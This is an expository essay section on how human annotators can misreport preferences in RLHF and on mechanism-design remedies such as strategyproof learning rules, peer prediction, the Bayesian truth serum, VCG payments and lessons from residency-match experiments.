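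### Pooled comparisons as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method of training a chatbot on many people's comparisons amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. They assume that developers have unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often. Under these assumptions, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the answers by the average share of comparisons that each one wins.

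Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, A, C. They all agree that C is bad.

| Answer | Average share of wins if everybody is honest | Average share of wins if B's supporters claim to prefer C to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

B's supporters can make B win if just over half of them each give one false answer about a comparison that doesn't include B. That is more than 20% of all annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues rely on earlier work on the Borda count to show that annotators have an incentive to misreport, and don't test whether annotators act on it.

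The voting rule arises from what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about it and 20% gain 20 points. Including the information gains the average user 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

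This can happen even when everyone is honest. With only two options, a student who needs the grant can't do better than voting for it, and she still loses. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in general no amount of such data can reveal which answer has the highest average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends this result to a wide class of models of how people choose, and concludes that developers need some information about annotators.

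A learner that tracks who gave each answer can estimate how strongly each person feels, but people can then exaggerate their preferences by answering more consistently than they honestly would. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who picks one type of answer 60% of the time values it about 0.4 points more than the alternative. If she picks it 88% of the time instead, the learner will estimate the difference at 2 points, five times its true size.

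Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some annotators had rated answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The standard model preferred the harmful reply in 25% of pairs. A model that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so in 13%, but was about 2 percentage points less accurate at recognising helpful answers.

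This reveals disagreement but doesn't remove the reason to misreport. It might even add another, since a small group could get an answer rejected by making it look controversial.

### How one annotator can mislead RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what it would take to make RLHF strategyproof. In their model, the learner describes each answer by features such as its detail and friendliness. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights differ from person to person. Every annotator compares a fixed set of answer pairs, choosing by the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic annotator picks false weights and makes every comparison as if they were her real ones. The developers want the answers with the highest average reward across annotators.

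MaxMin-RLHF, an existing method, tries to make the worst-off annotator as well off as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with two annotators and two answers to show that it isn't strategyproof.

In the paper's example, answer A scores ½ for detail and ½ for friendliness, and answer B scores ¾ for detail and 0 for friendliness. Ana cares only about detail, so her weights are 1 for detail and 0 for friendliness. Ben cares about both equally, so his are ½ and ½. Ana pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail by answering as if her weights were 1 and −1.

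| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true reward | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true reward | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Lower of the two if both are honest | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Ana's reward according to her false answers | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lower of the two after Ana lies | 0 | 0.375 |

If both are honest, the learner picks A, and Ana gets 0.50. If she lies, it picks B, and she gets 0.75, while Ben falls from 0.50 to 0.375. Letting the learner randomise reduces Ana's gain but doesn't remove it. The learner would then pick B with probability 4/7, which gives her about 0.64 on average.

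Methods that maximise the total reward have the same weakness, and a single liar can greatly reduce that total. Suppose 100 people would each gain 1 point from answer A, and one person would gain a hundredth of a point from answer B. If the learner accepts claims of up to 101 points, she can claim 101 for B, and the learner will choose it. In the version by Kleine Buening and colleagues, she does this by pretending to care about a feature that nobody values but that B happens to have.

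This worst case depends on the honest annotators using only a small fraction of the strength the learner allows. If each of the 100 people cared as strongly as the learner lets anyone claim, a single liar would have little effect. A tight limit on how strongly one person's preferences can count should therefore prevent the most extreme damage, although it would also undercount people who honestly care more than the limit allows.

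### What strategyproof RLHF has to give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total reward, even with unlimited data.

Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 point to that annotator and almost nothing to the others. They share a second choice worth almost 1 point to each of them. This second choice is worth nearly 10 points in total, while each favourite is worth about 1. A dictatorship picks one person's favourite, so it gets about a tenth of the possible total. The proof turns each election into an RLHF problem with one feature per candidate, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. The theorem's randomised version covers learners that randomise.

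The result holds because the annotators might have any preferences, so it doesn't mean that strategyproof methods usually do this badly. Designers can do better if they can rule out some preferences.

The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the observed answers most probable. It works as follows:

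1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her own comparisons, along with a range of weights that the data can't rule out.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators. Do this for every combination of weights within the ranges, which gives a set of possible medians.
3. Score each way of behaving by the lowest total it would get under any of these medians, and choose the one with the best score.

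The method assumes that the learner can adjust each feature without affecting the others, so a chatbot can combine any level of detail with any level of friendliness. If the learner also has everyone's exact reported weights, it sets a feature as high as possible when the median weight is positive and as low as possible when the median is negative. In effect, the annotators hold a majority vote on the direction of each feature. As in a vote between two candidates, lying doesn't help an annotator, because a false vote can only help the side they oppose.

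The median can fail when features are linked, as real features often are. Suppose there are three annotators, and the learner has to choose between the two answers from the previous example.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The median weights give answer A a score of 0.45 and answer B a score of 0.375, so the learner picks A. Ana would get 0.70 from A and 0.75 from B. If she claims that her weight on friendliness is −1, the median for friendliness falls to 0.1, A's score drops to 0.30, and the learner picks B. If the learner could have been both detailed and friendly, her lie would have changed nothing, because the median for friendliness would still have been positive.

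Even when the features are independent, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the learner estimates the weights from a limited number of comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The limit also depends on how well her comparisons cover everything the learner might end up doing, not just the best behaviour, because a lie could push the learner almost anywhere.

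Leaving out constants and how well the data cover the best behaviour, the average reward per annotator that the method gives up is at most about

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

where d is the number of features. The left-hand term falls as more annotators take part. The right-hand term rises with the number of annotators unless each of them also does much more work. With 1,000 annotators and 10 features, each person would have to make 10 million comparisons to bring it down to 1. This is an upper limit, so the method may do much better in practice, but the guarantee says little about a project with many annotators who each answer a few hundred questions.

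The left-hand term also relies on the median being close to the average when there are many annotators, which is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly on both sides of the average. In the Pell Grant example, the average is 3.2 points and the median is −1, however many people take part. A median rule would leave the information out, just as ordinary RLHF did.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid paying people for honesty because they think doing so is often impractical. Other researchers do use incentives for annotators. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) describes a mechanism that makes truthful reporting the best choice for groups that want different things from a model. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan consider annotators' effort as well as their honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation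 for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a method that rewards honest workers with more influence or pay over time.

### Voting on one choice at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that more strategyproof rules are possible when a system chooses between two options at a time, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. People can vote on each choice separately, and an extra vote for an option never makes the system less likely to choose it. Voting against the option you prefer therefore can't make the system more likely to choose it. The votes record which option people prefer but not how strongly, so nobody can gain by exaggerating.

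One rule of this type is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what she wants. Each person should be honest because her report matters only if the rule picks her, and then she gets her favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model that answers with some randomness can give everybody the same average result as a separate model for each person, or come as close to it as the developers like.

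Random dictatorship can still waste most of the possible benefit when a few people care a lot about something that most people mildly oppose. It would show the Pell Grant information to a fifth of users at random, for an average gain of 0.64 points instead of 3.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how large the loss can be. But the loss was modest when they applied the rule to real people's choices about kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems (dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit). In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 annotators, some people still ended up worse off than if the system had chosen at random.

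They also show that ordinary pooled RLHF can be strategyproof, which seems to contradict the Borda example. Their result holds only if annotators always choose the answer they prefer, since an annotator who sometimes picks the other answer could gain by being more consistent. The mix of questions must also be the same in training as in use.

The main difference is how the developers use the scores. In the Borda example, they use only the top answer, so B's supporters lose nothing by inflating C. In the model by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the system keeps choosing between pairs, with probabilities that depend on the scores. The same lie would make it choose B over A more often, but also C over A, and their result implies that the second effect hurts B's supporters more than the first helps them. RLHF as developers usually practise it is closer to the Borda example, because its last step trains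 the language model towards the highest-scoring answers.

*The Alignment Game* (2025) models another case, in which two parties influence a system over many rounds, and proves that neither can gain from a false report, whatever the other reports. That result holds for one particular process. Having only two people isn't enough to ensure honesty, since Ana gained from a false report under MaxMin-RLHF.

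### When the person has to live with the lie

An annotator who gives a false answer loses nothing by it directly. A cook who demonstrates a recipe has to eat the dinner. Fickinger and colleagues use this difference to get around Gibbard's theorem. In their model, a person tries to maximise

β × (her reward from her own demonstration) + (her reward from what the robot does afterwards)

Here β measures how much she cares about her own demonstration compared with what the robot does, not reliability. If β is high enough, she would lose more reward by giving a false demonstration than she could gain from the robot's behavior, so every learning rule becomes strategyproof.

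A smaller β can still reduce the opportunities for manipulation. Fickinger and colleagues analysed three people voting on three options, where the most votes wins and ties are broken at random. As β rose from 0 to 1, the share of possible preferences that allowed manipulation fell from a third to a ninth.

This suggests having AI systems learn from things people would do anyway, such as cooking dinner, instead of from teaching sessions. But if a system will be used for years, or by many people, lying to it can be worthwhile even when the person loses a lot by doing so. The woman with the paperclips gained far more from the robot's output than she lost on what she made herself.

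### One annotator among thousands

These results describe what people could gain by lying, but the gain may be too small to bother with. If the chatbot's bluntness is the average of 10,000 people's reports, Cleo moves it only 0.00001 by reporting 1 instead of 0.9. A hired annotator may never use the chatbot. To steer it, she would also need some idea of how her answers affect it, which companies seldom explain.

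Influence is much less evenly spread when a model learns about many subjects. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, but only 50 are about a small country's border dispute. An annotator who answers 20 of those supplies 40% of the evidence on that subject but only 0.02% of the whole dataset. The same happens in specialist work, where a company may have only a handful of doctors or lawyers to ask. These are the people most likely to have strong opinions about what the model should say.

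People may also misreport without expecting to change the result, much as they vote in national elections. In the ultimatum game experiments, participants gave up money to train an AI that only strangers would face. That would be hard to explain if people misreported only when they calculated that they would benefit.

Groups are a more serious threat than individuals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the formula that developers minimise in training as a hidden ballot box, and people have a reason to organise around it, as they do in any vote. In the Borda example, B's supporters need a fifth of all annotators, which would be difficult among hired staff who don't know each other but easier if a chatbot learned from a thumbs-up button that anybody could press.

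Strategyproof rules don't necessarily stop groups from gaining by misreporting together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on whether a chatbot should tell jokes and whether it should discuss politics, and the majority decides each question.

| | Value of jokes | Value of politics |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | +10 |
| Cleo | −1 | −1 |

If everybody is honest, both proposals lose by two votes to one. None of the three can gain by lying alone. But if Ana and Ben agree to support each other's proposal, both proposals pass, Ana and Ben gain 9 points each, and Cleo loses 2. The deal increases the total, but if each proposal cost Cleo 10 points instead of 1, the deal would still go through and the total would fall.

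A single median is harder for a group to manipulate. To raise it, somebody whose ideal is at or below the median would have to report a number above it, and that person would be worse off. But the median offers no special protection against extra voters. If 10,000 people have ideals spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average and the median are both 0.5. Adding 500 fake accounts that all report 1 raises the average to 0.524 and the median to 0.525.

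Fickinger and colleagues make a similar distinction about Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages. The users sent extreme messages in large numbers. A better learning rule can reduce the effect of extreme messages, but a company has to control who can take part and how often to deal with the number of messages.

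## Paying for honest answers, and whether people give them

The learning rules in the previous section make lies useless. A company can also try to pay annotators for honest answers, but it can't see what an annotator thinks, so every payment scheme needs something else to compare her answer with.

### When somebody can check the answer

Suppose a company asks an annotator how likely a chatbot's code is to pass its tests, and she thinks the chance is 70%. After running the tests, the company might pay her a dollar multiplied by the probability she gave to the actual result. She would then earn 58 cents on average by saying 70% and 70 cents by saying 100%, so she would have a financial incentive to claim certainty.

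Under a proper scoring rule, her honest probability earns the most on average. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, compare the best-known ones, including these two:

Logarithmic score = ln(p)

Quadratic score = 2p − (the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she gave)

Here p is the probability she gave to what actually happened. The table shows her average score if the true chance is 70%.

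| Probability she reports | Paid in proportion to p | Logarithmic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.76 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.70 | no lower limit | 0.40 |

The company can add a constant to these scores or multiply them by any positive number, and honesty will still be best. But the rules assume she cares only about her average pay. A cautious person might move her answer towards 50% to make her pay more predictable. Miller and colleagues suggest paying such people in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that a higher score means a better chance of winning.

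Scoring rules also need an observable outcome. *Collective Revelation* gives the example of whether red wine is better than white, which no test will ever show, and many questions about chatbots have no observable outcome either.

Developers can still check some answers by mixing in "golden questions", whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a test with 90 annotators from Prolific. The researchers picked seven ordinary comparisons at random and used as golden questions the two on which a reward model was most certain, with a probability above 0.9999. Annotators earned a bonus worth half their basic pay if they got both golden questions right, which someone clicking at random would do only a quarter of the time.

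*Users as Annotators* (2025) adapts the idea to unpaid, unvetted users. The developers show each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and give more weight to users who tend to prefer that model's answers. Suppose attentive users pick the better model 80% of the time and careless ones 50%. An attentive user is then about 47 times as likely as a careless one to pick the better model in exactly 16 of 20 comparisons.

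These checks deal with carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) expects annotators to answer at random to save effort if nobody monitors them, but doesn't assume they mean harm. Someone who wants to change what a chatbot says about a border dispute can easily pass the same checks. She answers the easy questions honestly, which earns her the bonus or the extra weight, and lies only about the dispute.

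### Paying people to agree

If nobody knows the right answer, a company can compare annotators with each other. The obvious way is to pay a bonus to anyone who gives the same answer as a randomly chosen colleague. Suppose an annotator prefers answer B but thinks that 70% of the others will choose A. With a $1 bonus, she earns 70 cents on average by saying A and 30 cents by saying B. If everyone who prefers B reasons this way, the data will show complete agreement even though 30% of people disagreed.

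Miller and colleagues' alternative, peer prediction, uses her answer to predict a colleague's answer and pays her for the accuracy of the prediction. It works in three steps:

1. The annotator says whether she likes an answer.
2. The company calculates how likely a colleague is to like it, given what she said.
3. The company pays her by a proper scoring rule, using that probability and what the colleague actually says.

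Miller and colleagues illustrate this with product reviews, but the same numbers can apply to chatbot answers. In this example, half the answers are good and half are bad, and people like a good answer 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. If an annotator likes an answer, a colleague has a 71% chance of liking it too, and if she dislikes it, the colleague still has a 54% chance of liking it.

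An annotator who dislikes the answer would lie if the company paid her for agreeing with a colleague, because the colleague is more likely than not to like it. With peer prediction and the logarithmic rule, she scores −0.69 on average if she is honest. If she says she likes the answer, the company overestimates the chance that her colleague will like it, and her average score falls to −0.76. (Miller and colleagues get −0.75 because they round the probabilities first.) She can leave this arithmetic to the company, but she has to trust the company to do it properly.

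The company needs to know how common good answers are and how often people like good and bad ones. Annotators must agree with its estimates and know nothing else that helps to predict what their colleagues will say. The last condition often fails. Suppose an annotator dislikes an answer full of bullet points but knows that her colleagues love them. She can then predict their reaction better than the company can, and may say she likes the answer. Miller and colleagues compare this to a "yes-man" who says what he thinks the boss will say. They suggest asking about each quality separately, so that she can report her views of both the layout and the content.

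### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum doesn't require the company to know any of these probabilities. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer then scores highly if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(share of people who gave the answer / average share that people predicted)

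The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them. The full method also pays people for accurate predictions.

The annotator who prefers B expects 30% of people to agree with her. She thinks people who prefer A will predict only 15% for B, because they know fewer people like her. If she is right, the average prediction for B will be about 18%, and B will score ln(0.30/0.18), or about 0.5. The average prediction for A will be about 80%, so A will score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.1. She can therefore expect a higher score for saying B, even though she expects to be in the minority.

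The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everybody else's. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) cites a classic experiment in which researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign. Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be willing too. The theory assumes much more than this, including that people who give the same answer make the same predictions, but real people's predictions vary a lot.

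Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, including 24 that the researchers had made up. A third of the participants in each group won $25 each, chosen by highest truth-serum score in one group and at random in the other. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

People paid by the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items and about as many of the real ones. They also spent about a minute longer on the survey. The researchers had told them that the method rewards honesty and that an MIT professor had invented it, so they may have been responding to the message as well as the money. But in another experiment, the researchers didn't explain the scoring, and people still claimed to recognise fewer made-up items as the survey went on.

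The temptation to lie was small in the first experiment. Claiming all 24 made-up items would have earned someone an extra $2.40 but risked their chance of $25. *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, describes a survey on a more sensitive subject, which asked psychologists anonymously about their own questionable research practices. More of them admitted to these when the survey used the truth serum.

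### When everybody gives the same answer

Both methods make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to lie, but there are other equilibria too. Suppose every annotator says she likes every answer. With the peer-prediction numbers above, someone who joins in scores ln(0.71), or −0.34, while someone who says she dislikes an answer scores −0.62. Nobody has a reason to stop, and everyone earns more than the honest average of −0.63, even though the company is paying for data that contain no information.

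*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) says that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium in peer prediction. It shows how to change the payments so that honesty is, at least when people choose between two reports. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives two main reasons why organisations seldom use peer prediction. One is the existence of these other equilibria, and the other is that the organisation has to know the probabilities in advance.

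In 2014, Gao and colleagues tested which equilibrium people choose. Their players on Mechanical Turk took the role of children collecting sweets on Halloween. Each game took place at one of two types of house. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player privately received a sweet and reported its kind to a clown, who paid each player by comparing that report with another player's.

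In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds. Honest players would have earned $0.91 a round on average, but if everybody had always said "M&M's", they would all have earned $1.50. The share of games in which everyone did this rose from 8% to about 46%. Only 5% of games ended with everyone answering honestly.

The researchers then tried to remove the temptation to give the same answer as everyone else. In one version, people played in groups of four, and if all four gave the same answer, any player could have earned more by switching. In another, giving the same answer as everyone else paid $0.15, compared with an average of $0.50 for honesty. People mostly stopped giving the same answer, but no game in either version settled on honesty.

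People who got a flat $0.90 whatever they said were much more honest. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, although lying would have cost them nothing. The comparison isn't perfect, because these people played alone, while the others could see what their group had reported. All the players also knew which sweet they had without any effort, whereas an annotator has to read two long answers before she has an honest opinion. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth is no harder than playing strategically.

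Annotators who never meet would find it harder to settle on a shared answer than three people playing together for 20 rounds. But some rules are obvious enough to follow without any discussion, such as always choosing the longer reply.

### An annotator who cares about the model

Even if everyone else is honest, these payments rely on an annotator caring only about the money. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that research on eliciting information generally assumes that people gain nothing from how their reports are used. An annotator who wants a chatbot to take her side in a border dispute does gain something, so she weighs the bonus she would lose by misreporting against the influence she would get.

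Miller and colleagues suggest making the bonus large enough to outweigh whatever an annotator would gain by lying. In their example, an annotator who dislikes an answer loses about 0.07 points by lying about it. If she would gain $1 from the lie, the company has to pay about $15 a point, and her pay for a single rating could then vary by about $13, depending on what she and a colleague said. If she would gain $100, both amounts would be 100 times larger.

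The company doesn't know how much she cares, so it would have to pay everyone enough to satisfy the most partisan annotator it expects. Miller and colleagues add that large payments may also make people put in more effort than their ratings are worth. They suggest cheaper precautions, such as choosing reviewers at random and excluding those with a personal interest.

### Charging people for their influence

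Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments directly address people's interest in the outcome. Each person reports how much money each outcome is worth to them, and the rule picks the outcome with the highest total. Each person then pays for the loss their report imposes on everyone else.

Suppose three departments share a chatbot. Ana's department values detailed answers at $30 a month. Ben's values brief answers at $20 and Cleo's at $15, so brief answers win by $35 to $30.

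Without Ben, detailed answers would have won by $30 to $15. He therefore pays $15, the net amount his report costs the other two departments. Without Cleo, detailed answers would have won by $30 to $20, so she pays $10. Ana pays nothing because her report didn't change the result. She could have won by claiming more than $35, but she would have paid $35 for something worth $30 to her. Ben can't lower his payment by claiming less than $20, and if he claims less than $15 he loses the brief answers.

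The rule is strategyproof, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to it because it uses money as well as votes. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that several researchers have extended such payments to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes versions that combine several participants' reward models.

VCG can suit a few organisations sharing a model, but it suits ordinary preference data badly. It requires people to state how much an outcome is worth to them in money, and an annotator who picks one of two answers doesn't do that. Even if a developer estimates the strength of her preference from many comparisons, the result isn't in dollars. Asking annotators for dollar values would give more influence to people with more money. A hired annotator who will never use the chatbot has no value of her own to report,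 so charging her for influence makes little sense.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation. To work out what Ben owes, the company has to know what it would have done without him. Doing this for three departments means working out three more results, but for 1,000 annotators it could mean training 1,000 more models, unless the company finds a good approximation.

VCG payments also do little to stop people from cheating together. If Ben and Cleo each claim that brief answers are worth $100, brief answers would win even if one of their reports were removed, so neither of them pays anything.

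### Honest procedures, dishonest reports

All these schemes assume that people will answer honestly when honesty earns them the most. Economists have tested this assumption in settings where the stakes are much higher than an annotator's bonus.

Graduating doctors in the United States get their first hospital posts through a national matching system, in which students and training programmes rank each other. The algorithm tries to place each student at her first choice, and each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to the number of places it has. A student who is turned away goes to her next choice, where she can displace a lower-ranked student who got there earlier. Putting an unlikely programme first therefore never hurts her chances at the others, and an honest list is best whatever anybody else does.

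Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, tested 1,714 medical students just after they had submitted their real lists. Researchers usually can't tell whether a list is honest because they don't know what the person wants. In this experiment, gift cards set the value of each of five imaginary programmes, from $50 for the best to $7.50 for the worst. The algorithm was the same as in the real match, so students should have ranked the programmes by value.

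Of the students, 23.3% did not give honest lists. Most of these put the programmes in the wrong order, and the rest left some out. Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for those who gave honest lists. Part of that gap comes from the test scores the researchers had randomly assigned, because students with low scores both earned less and misreported more.

The imaginary task probably reflects what students do in the real match. Among those who admitted misreporting to the real system, 33.0% also misreported in the experiment, compared with 22.6% of the others. Distrust of the organisers can't explain much of the misreporting, since 97.3% of students trusted them to run the algorithm honestly.

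Researchers can spot misreports in some real rankings without knowing what the person wants. In Israel's match for master's degrees in psychology, applicants can rank the same programme twice, once with funding and once without. *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* reports that the organisers told applicants in many ways that honesty was best. Yet applicants often ranked a programme without funding above the same programme with funding, according to *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*. They may have thought that asking for money would hurt their chances of admission.

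Similar mistakes occur in Hungarian college admissions, where Rees-Jones and Skowronek say that richer students are more likely to give up a chance at a scholarship. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) cites an estimate that 12–19% of such obvious misreports cost the applicant an average of $3,000 to $3,500. The rest cost nothing, so most people who misreport get no sign that they made a mistake.

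Most researchers think people misreport because they misunderstand the procedure. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* argues instead that some students misreport deliberately, because they would be disappointed to miss a school they had ranked highly. To look for a similar effect, Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked a random half of their students, before they made their lists, where they expected to match. This made no significant difference. Students who did better on a reasoning test were more likely to be honest, which suggests that confusion is at least part of the explanation.

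### Making honesty obvious

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, asks why people find some of these procedures easier than others. In a second-price auction, which is the VCG rule for a single object, everybody submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth $10 to a bidder, bidding $10 is best, but this isn't obvious, because she might lose with a bid of $10 or win for $8 with a bid of $11. To see that $11 is no better, she has to realise that whenever a bid of $11 wins at $8, a bid of $10 would have won at $8 too.

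In a clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. If the item is worth $10 to a bidder, quitting below that price gets her nothing, and staying in until $10 can't leave her worse off. Once the price passes $10, staying in can only lose her money. She can therefore decide when to quit without thinking about what the others might do.

Li calls a procedure obviously strategyproof if, at the first point where a lie would make a participant act differently, the worst result she could get from honesty is at least as good as the best she could get from the lie.

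He tested the idea on 144 people in groups of four. In some auctions, the closing price would have equalled the second-highest value if everyone had bid perfectly. Over the first five rounds, the second-highest bid missed that value by an average of $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with a clock. Over the next five, the average errors fell to $4.99 and $1.77.

In another part of the experiment, people divided four cash prizes among themselves, with priority set at random. They either submitted ranked lists, which a computer used to assign the prizes, or took turns picking from the prizes that were left. Honest choices lead to the same result either way, but 36% of games with lists didn't reach it, compared with 7% of games with turns. Li repeated this with 404 new people, a single round and prizes 12 times as large. The figures were 40% and 8%, so higher stakes didn't solve the problem.

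Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) replicated Li's auction experiment in *Obviousness around the clock*. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, they write that people's learning depends largely on how the auction presents its feedback, as well as on what the feedback contains. The clock auction's advantage may therefore come partly from its display.

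Li's test isn't a perfect guide to what people find confusing. A majority vote between two options fails it, because a voter can back her favourite and lose, or vote against it and see it win, though few people would find such a vote confusing. Some useful procedures also have no obviously strategyproof version. Rees-Jones and Skowronek note that this is true of stable matching systems like the one for doctors.

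Random dictatorship, which picks one person and does what she wants, can make honesty the obvious choice if the company draws a name first and asks only that person. She can then see that she will get whatever she chooses. If the company collected everybody's answers before drawing a name, people might wonder whether some cleverer answer would help. The drawback of asking only one person is that the company learns only her opinion on each question.

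### Telling people what their answers do

The Israeli applicants show that a company can't get honest answers just by telling people that honesty is best. The claim also has to be true. Li notes that Google's advertising material once appeared to imply that its online ad auction was strategyproof, when it wasn't. People who have heard false claims like this have good reason to doubt later ones.

RLHF as developers usually practise it isn't strategyproof, so an accurate explanation of it could teach some annotators how to exaggerate. A developer who wants to be open about the process should therefore change the learning rule first, if possible, and then explain it. Otherwise, the developer can still ask for honest answers, but shouldn't claim that honesty will always serve the annotator best.

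Good advice may help people answer honestly. Medical students who had taken advice from the matching system's website were 12 percentage points more likely to give honest lists, or 10 points after Rees-Jones and Skowronek allowed for other differences, though this may be because careful students are more likely to read the website. Advice from other students made no significant difference after the same adjustment, and much of the advice that students described was wrong. Users of a music or video service mostly have to rely on advice from other users.

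People who understand a procedure gain an advantage over those who don't. In the residency experiment, women were 8 percentage points more likely to misreport than men. A model could likewise serve people worse if they misunderstand how it learns from them, even under a rule that rewards honesty.

Advising people on their own interests may not be enough to make them answer honestly when they care about what the model does to others. In the ultimatum game experiments, people turned down money in order to train an AI that only strangers would face. Telling them how to earn the most would not remove that motive, and if told nothing, they would have to guess what the AI was learning.

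A developer could test whether annotators understand a procedure by copying the residency experiment. The developer would give each annotator made-up preferences, with a cash value for each way the chatbot might behave, and have her answer comparisons under the real learning rule. Because the developer would know her assigned preferences, it could count her false answers and try different explanations of the procedure until annotators gave fewer.
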